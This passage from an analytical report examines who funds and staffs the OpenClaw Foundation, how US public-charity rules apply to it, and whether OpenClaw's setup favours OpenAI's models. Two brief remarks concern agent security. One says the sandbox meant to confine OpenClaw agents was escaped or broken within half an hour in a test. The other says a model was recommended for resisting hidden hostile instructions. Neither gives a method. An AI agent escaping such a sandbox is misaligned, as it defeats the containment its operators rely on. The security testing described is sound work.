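Claw Labs is harder to value. OpenAI employs the team and decides how large it is. The team's stated purpose, "shared product improvements", could mean that OpenAI's engineers contribute improvements to OpenClaw. It could also mean that they study what works in OpenClaw and build it into OpenAI's products. The MIT licence allows OpenAI to do this without contributing anything in return, so the team's existence doesn't show how much OpenClaw benefits.

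The public record of code changes could help answer that, because it shows who submitted each change. The activity report for 25 May showed almost no code from the OpenAI maintainers other than Steinberger, though Claw Labs may not have existed yet. A count of the whole team's changes over several months would be much better evidence, but OpenAI has not published the members' names.

Steinberger's time is the most valuable part of OpenAI's support. OpenAI pays his salary, so the foundation has the project's leader without paying him. Neither OpenAI nor Steinberger has published his pay or how he divides his week. His large share of the commits on 25 May is a bad measure of his hours on the project when coding agents write most of the code.

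OpenAI is the only supporter on both of the project's public lists. The July list named major donors, and in an August copy of the README, the OpenClaw Foundation listed six sponsors: OpenAI, GitHub, Nvidia, Vercel, Blacksmith and Convex. OpenAI is therefore the only named supporter that both gives the foundation a large donation and helps build and run the software.

### Engineers and infrastructure from other companies

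Nvidia, Microsoft, Red Hat and Tencent mainly contribute people and code. None was named as a major donor in July, though Morin and Steinberger wrote that there were "many more in the pipeline".

| Supporter | Money for the foundation | People | Services and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Largest donor; amount not public | Institute staff; number not public | Research |
| Offline Holdings | Major donor; amount not public | None announced | None announced |
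| Lobster Computer Company | Major donor; amount not public | None announced | None announced |
| OpenAI | Major donor; amount not public | Steinberger, Claw Labs | Model use, Codex Security |
| Nvidia | Project sponsor; no donation announced | Help with security | Secure runtime for OpenClaw |
| Microsoft | None announced | At least three maintainers in May | Windows app, code contributions |
| Red Hat | Sponsor since September; amount not public | A team with a core maintainer | Security and packaging work |
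| Tencent | None announced | Full-time maintainers | Direct line to its security team |

Tencent's contribution is the easiest to compare with OpenAI's, because it consists of full-time people working on security, stability and ClawHub. Microsoft's engineers work largely on making OpenClaw run well on Windows, which helps many users but also serves Microsoft. Nvidia has worked on hardening the code and on a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach. Steinberger either escaped the sandbox integration or broke it within half an hour, according to the notes on his April talk in *OpenClaw Foundation*.

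In a version of its announcement from 8 September, Red Hat called itself a "founding member" of the foundation, but the title of Watt's version the next day used the word "sponsors" instead. A member of a non-profit can have voting rights, while a sponsor normally only gives support. The foundation has not announced any members, and the new wording may be a simple correction.

In the earlier version, Red Hat named no sum of money but promised engineers, led by the maintainer Sally O'Malley, who would divide their work between OpenClaw and OpenShell, Nvidia's secure runtime. Red Hat said it wanted a neutral foundation because, when a project grows this fast, people worry that "a single corporate backer might suddenly change the license" or move free features into a paid version. It did not name OpenAI, but no other company fits the description as well. Red Hat also has a commercial reason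 to want neutrality, since it wants to sell businesses the systems they run OpenClaw on.

Several smaller companies supply the infrastructure. Blacksmith provides the machines that test each change to the code, and Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub provide services that keep the project online. Replacing any of them would be inconvenient, but the foundation could buy similar services from other firms.

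### If OpenAI withdrew

If OpenAI ended all its support, the foundation would lose a major donation. But the university gives more, and companies that build products on OpenClaw would have good reason to replace the lost money. How soon the foundation needed that money would depend on its savings, which are not public.

Other AI companies could provide the free model use instead. Anthropic, Google or one of the Chinese laboratories might be willing, since supplying the project's developers would be a cheap way to improve how its own models work with OpenClaw. Developers would have to adjust tools they had built around Codex, and Steinberger, who prefers Codex, would probably object. Security staff at Tencent and Red Hat could cover some of Codex Security's work, and other companies also make tools that look for flaws.

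Steinberger would be much harder to replace. Koc and the foundation's other engineers could keep OpenClaw running, but none of them has his authority with the volunteers, and the foundation has no public plan for choosing a successor.

The project would not necessarily lose Steinberger if OpenAI stopped funding the foundation, since he can afford to work unpaid again. If OpenAI dismissed him, he might well have more time for the project. The greater danger is that OpenAI keeps him busy with other work, which it could do while still donating.

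This makes the donation a less important source of influence than it first appears. If the board fears losing OpenAI's gift, it can look for other donors, but raising money won't win back the time of someone who is happy in his job.

### The public support test

US tax law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations, which face stricter rules. Despite its name, the OpenClaw Foundation could be either. An organisation funded mainly by donations usually qualifies as a public charity by passing the IRS's public support test, which requires at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public.

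A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support for the five years, but they count in full toward that total, so a very large gift from one company makes the public support test harder to pass. The IRS also treats close relatives and the companies they control as one donor. If the Morins own Offline Holdings, its gifts and theirs would share a single 2% limit.

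The 2% limit doesn't apply to gifts from government bodies or from charities that themselves have broad public support. The University of Michigan is a public institution established under the state's constitution, so its gift probably counts in full. The limit does apply to money that another donor has earmarked. If OpenAI gave the university a grant on the understanding that it would go to OpenClaw's foundation, the IRS would treat OpenAI as the donor. The limit would also apply to a gift from Lobster Computer Company, because it is a business, even though some of its capital comes from the university's endowment.

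In this invented example, a foundation receives $10 million over five years, including $3 million from a state university and $4 million from OpenAI. Another firm gives $2 million, and many small donors give a total of $1 million. The 2% limit is $200,000. If the university had given nothing, the total would be $7 million and the limit $140,000.

| Donor | Gift | Counts as public support | Counts without the university's gift |
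|---|---|---|---|
| State university | $3 million | $3 million | None |
| OpenAI | $4 million | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Another firm | $2 million | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Small donors | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total | $10 million | $4.4 million (44%) | $1.28 million of $7 million (18%) |

The foundation comfortably passes the one-third threshold with the university's gift but falls well short without it. A single public donor can therefore decide the result, which may be one reason the university's support is so useful to OpenClaw.

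A charity that falls short can still avoid being classed as a private foundation if it has at least 10% public support, actively raises money from the public, and has other facts in its favour, such as a board that represents the community. The foundation in the example, with its 18% public support, could try to qualify this way.

To qualify as a public charity, a new organization must show that it can reasonably expect to pass the public support test. It then keeps that status for its first five tax years, whatever it raises. If the OpenClaw Foundation's first tax year was 2026, its figures will not affect its status until 2031, when it could pass based on its support from either 2026 to 2030 or 2027 to 2031.

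The foundation most likely relies on the public support test, since it depends on gifts, but this has not been confirmed publicly. Morin and Steinberger wrote only that it was a 501(c)(3), which could also mean a private foundation or a charity that qualifies in another way, such as through income from its services. The IRS letter recognising its status should show which applies.

Passing the public support test would show that the foundation's money does not come overwhelmingly from a few private donors, but it would not show that the foundation is independent of OpenAI. In the example, the foundation passes even though OpenAI is its largest donor. If the other gifts stayed the same, OpenAI could raise its own to about $7.6 million, or 56% of the total, before public support fell below a third. A board that relied on one company for more than half its income would find it hard to refuse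 that company anything important.

Failing could restrict OpenAI more than passing would. A private foundation generally may not buy goods or services from its substantial donors, though it may accept them for free. A public charity may do business with a donor if the terms are fair and the charity does not serve the donor's private interests.

The test also doesn't cover who appoints the board or makes technical decisions, and it excludes donated services. Steinberger's salary and the work of Claw Labs would not count, and the free model use probably wouldn't either. In the example, if OpenAI cancelled its $4 million donation but changed nothing else, public support would rise from 44% to 69%, and Steinberger would still work for OpenAI.

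## Whether OpenClaw treats rival AI models equally

OpenClaw supports more companies' models than it did before Steinberger joined OpenAI. But since he joined, its developers have stopped recommending Anthropic's models, and the Mac app now tries OpenAI's Codex before Claude. OpenClaw has also introduced some improvements for OpenAI's models first.

The model companies caused part of this shift. Anthropic restricted its subscribers' use of OpenClaw in spring 2026, while OpenAI welcomed them. OpenClaw's developers had no control over those pricing decisions, but they decide which models the software supports, which one it picks for a new user, and how much work each receives.

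### How OpenClaw connects to a model

A new user can give OpenClaw access to a model in several ways. One is an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. The company then charges for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A subscription such as ChatGPT Plus or Claude Max costs a fixed monthly fee and has usage limits. A model can also run on the user's computer, with no charge per token.

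The runtime is the part of the harness that calls the model in a loop and runs its tools. OpenClaw has its own runtime, called PI, but it can also use OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Two people using the same model in OpenClaw can get different results if their runtimes differ.

### Which models people can use

OpenClaw's *Model Providers* listed 14 options in its starter set on 16 February, the day after the announcements. OpenClaw's *Model provider quickstart* listed 27 in July and 33 by November. The growth is a little less impressive than it looks, because some newer entries, such as Runway, mainly generate images or video, and xAI and Mistral had been in the full catalogue all along. Every company on the February list was still listed in November, including Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI.

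This fits Steinberger's goal, set in February, of supporting more models. Google has done less well. In July, OpenClaw's Mac app could detect an existing login for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. By November it no longer did, and Gemini users had to set up access through one of Google's developer services. The documentation doesn't include a reason for the change, but the July version described the Gemini CLI login as "unofficial", so Google may never have approved it.

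### What the set-up process suggests

OpenClaw favored Anthropic's models before the OpenAI deal. On 24 January, when the software was still called Clawdbot, OpenClaw's *Onboarding Wizard (CLI)* (2026) marked an Anthropic API key as "recommended". OpenClaw's *docs* from the same period said that for personal assistant work "nothing comes close to Opus", Anthropic's top model at the time, and suggested the $200 Claude subscription to heavy users.

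An early copy of OpenClaw's README listed OpenAI as a sponsor but still strongly recommended a Claude subscription with Opus 4.6, partly because that model was better at resisting hostile instructions hidden in text. In a later copy, the OpenClaw Foundation instead advised people to use the strongest recent model available to them. The new wording is more neutral, but it also removed an advantage for OpenAI's main rival.

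The project released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August as version 2026.8.1. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that set-up now starts from whatever is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models. Rudolph wrote that the project was not asking anyone to trust "one company, one model, or one AI provider".

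The software still has to try one connection first. By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Onboarding overview*, a fresh installation of the Mac app used the first of these that worked:

1. accounts already saved in OpenClaw
2. a Codex login
3. a Claude Code login
4. an OpenAI API key, then an Anthropic API key
5. a model already running on the computer

Someone who pays for ChatGPT and Claude and has logged in to both companies' coding agents therefore starts with OpenAI. If nothing works, the app installs the Codex plugin and asks the user to sign in with ChatGPT.

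There is a reasonable case for trying Codex first. OpenAI openly allows people to use their subscriptions this way, while Anthropic has changed its rules several times, so a default that relied on an Anthropic subscription might stop working. That reason doesn't apply to API keys, because both companies sell API access for this kind of use. OpenClaw's developers may have put OpenAI's key first only because they had to choose some order.

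The effect is limited because OpenClaw keeps any model a user has already configured, and people who install it from the terminal choose their own connection. Adding an OpenAI account doesn't replace Claude either. According to OpenClaw's September documentation, the software switched to GPT-5.6 only if no main model had been set. The effect is greatest for new Mac users with no strong preference, who are also the least likely to change the default later.

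### Codex became the default for OpenAI's models

OpenAI gained its clearest technical advantage in May, when OpenClaw began sending requests for OpenAI models to Codex unless the user had arranged otherwise. In April, OpenClaw's *Codex Harness* (2026) had described the Codex runtime as "off by default". Zhang (2026), in *OpenClaw Integrates Codex for Smoother OpenAI Agent Turns*, dated the change to 14 May. OpenClaw kept control of the chat apps, the agent's memory and its scheduled jobs.

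OpenClaw's developers explained the main benefit in a post on the project's website. An agent may have dozens of tools, and describing them all at the start of every conversation is expensive and makes the model more likely to pick the wrong one. With Codex, the model can search for a tool and load its description only when needed. The developers were building a similar search for other models, but it was still experimental. They admitted OpenAI's models had "the most complete version of that experience" for the time being.

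OpenClaw did not have to make this choice. Hermes, a rival open-source agent, can use the same runtime, but Nous Research's *Codex App-Server Runtime* describes it as "opt-in only". The choice also gives OpenAI more influence over the product, because OpenAI now builds both the model and the agent loop for people who use its models.

The developers took steps to stop other models from falling behind. According to release notes from May, they added tests that compare Codex with PI over 20-turn conversations, with an optional 100-turn version, and made some of the comparisons part of the checks before each release (OpenClaw, 2026).

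Claude subscribers now have something similar to the Codex arrangement. According to *Anthropic*, OpenClaw's documentation page on Claude, OpenClaw can run Claude through an installed copy of Claude Code. It reads Claude Code's own list of models, so a new Claude model can appear without an OpenClaw update. Keeping this working takes effort that developers would have little reason to make if they wanted to push users towards OpenAI. People who use Claude with an API key normally get OpenClaw's own runtime.

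### Anthropic's changing subscription rules

Anthropic was already restricting some subscribers by 27 March, when Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how to move to open models, whose weights anyone can download. On 4 April, all Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through outside tools such as OpenClaw, and subscribers had to pay separately for it.

TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes Anthropic as writing that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". The Decoder gave the date as 5 April and reported that subscribers would receive a one-time credit worth a month's fee. TechRadar also reported that OpenClaw's founders accused Anthropic of locking out open source. Steinberger was not a neutral critic, because by then he worked for Anthropic's biggest competitor.

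The April rule was probably not retaliation for Steinberger's move to OpenAI, despite the timing. Anthropic had blocked his friend under its subscription rules before Steinberger took the job, and the April rule also covered other tools.

The cost argument is also plausible. New Claw Times' *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Subscriptions to 3.2 Million OpenClaw Users for $23/Month* cites a marketer's estimate that one agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access in a day. The same issue also gives a figure of $1,500 to $5,000 or more a month for heavy use, which is easier to believe. Even $1,500 a month is more than seven times the price of a $200 subscription.

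The rule then changed repeatedly. By late April, OpenClaw's documentation stated that Anthropic staff had said using a Claude Code login with OpenClaw was "allowed again", according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC. In mid-May, Anthropic announced that outside tools would instead draw on a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* put the credit at $20 to $200. The June edition of OpenClaw's *Anthropic* gave 15 June as the expected date of the change.

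On that day Anthropic paused the plan. As of late November, a Claude subscription again covers OpenClaw use, within the subscription's ordinary limits, and the separate credit isn't available. Anthropic is still revising the plan, so this may change.

### OpenAI's offer to ChatGPT subscribers

OpenAI announced on 2 May that ChatGPT subscribers could use their accounts with OpenClaw. New Claw Times, a newsletter produced by AI agents, gave the price as $23 a month with the model GPT-5.4. ChatGPT Plus has long cost $20 in the US, so the $23 may include tax.

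The announcement changed less than it seemed to. On 6 February, before Steinberger's move, OpenClaw's *OpenAI* (2026) already explained how to sign in with a ChatGPT subscription. A March copy added that OpenAI "explicitly supports" this use. New Claw Times was wrong to call ChatGPT OpenClaw's default way to sign in and pay. In July, the example in OpenClaw's provider guide still set Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model.

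OpenAI also extended the offer beyond OpenClaw. The code editor Zed lets users sign in with ChatGPT, and so does the software company Docker, according to Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)*. OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to make the offer, because Anthropic's limits gave it a chance to win over heavy users.

Cost differences between models can matter more than any of this. OpenClaw's November documentation lists prices per million input tokens from $0.10 for Claude Haiku 5.5 with shorter prompts to $10 for Claude Fable 5.1. An analyst writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* cut costs about 20-fold by sending requests to Moonshot's Kimi instead of Claude. Users can easily switch from an expensive model, but many will first spend money on whichever model they got at set-up.

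### NemoClaw and Microsoft Scout

Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw, Nvidia's open Nemotron models and OpenShell with a single command. The agent can then run privately on the owner's hardware. According to OpenClaw's launch statement, Siemens and several makers of engineering software were using it to build agents for work such as checking chip designs.

NemoClaw shows that another company can distribute OpenClaw with its own models as the default, but the MIT licence would allow that even if the main version strongly favoured OpenAI. The main version's ordinary set-up is more relevant, and it can now find local models. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* has users skip the choice of provider during set-up and connect their local model afterwards. But the Mac app can now find a local model already running in common programs such as Ollama, though it looks there last.

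Microsoft Scout, a product for businesses, also builds on OpenClaw. Its agents run continuously and have their own identities, so a company can control what each one may do. Scout is weaker evidence of neutrality than NemoClaw, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and the launch statement doesn't name the models Scout uses.

### What the usage and contribution figures can show

No public data show which models OpenClaw's users choose. Amplifying, a website that tracks AI agents, ranked OpenClaw ninth among coding apps on OpenRouter in August, with about 165 billion tokens, but gave no breakdown by model. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, so its figures exclude people who use a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, buy access directly or run a model at home. New Claw Times wrote that Claude was the most popular model among heavy users before April but gave no figures.

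Nobody has published a count of code contributions by employer, either, and the activity report for 25 May covers only one day.

OpenClaw has been quick to support OpenAI's models. It added GPT-5.4 on 5 March, the day OpenAI released it (OpenClaw, 2026). But its documentation had also included GPT-5.3 Codex one day after that model's release in February, before Steinberger announced his new job. This speed would suggest favouritism only if OpenClaw took longer to add rivals' models.

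### A check for each release

A reader could test this by keeping the same three records for every major release.

The first check is which model OpenClaw uses by default. The reader would install OpenClaw on a clean Mac with only a Codex login, then only a Claude Code login, then both, then neither. The last two cases are the most informative, because in both a fair set-up process would ask the user to choose.

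The second is the delay before OpenClaw supports a new model. For each model, the reader would count the days from its launch to the first stable OpenClaw release that supports it, entering zero if no update is needed. The reader would then compare the median for OpenAI's last five models with the medians for Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, using medians so that one late release doesn't distort the result. The count for API users should be separate, because people who sign in through Codex or Claude Code can get new models automatically.

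The third is a list of features that work with only one company's models. The project is not to blame if a rival offers nothing OpenClaw could connect to for a given feature. But if a connection is possible and the feature still doesn't work with the rival's models after three major releases, the developers should have to explain why.

| Check | Before 15 February 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
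| Default model | Set-up recommended an Anthropic key; the user chose | The Mac app tries Codex before Claude and falls back on ChatGPT sign-in |
| Delay | One day for GPT-5.3 Codex; no comparison with rivals | Claude Code users can get new models without an update; no full comparison |
| One-company features | Sign-in with either a ChatGPT or a Claude subscription | OpenAI's models use Codex by default; Claude can use Claude Code |

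On this evidence, the default is the clearest case of unequal treatment. It would be easy to fix by having the Mac app let users choose when it finds both a Codex login and a Claude Code login.
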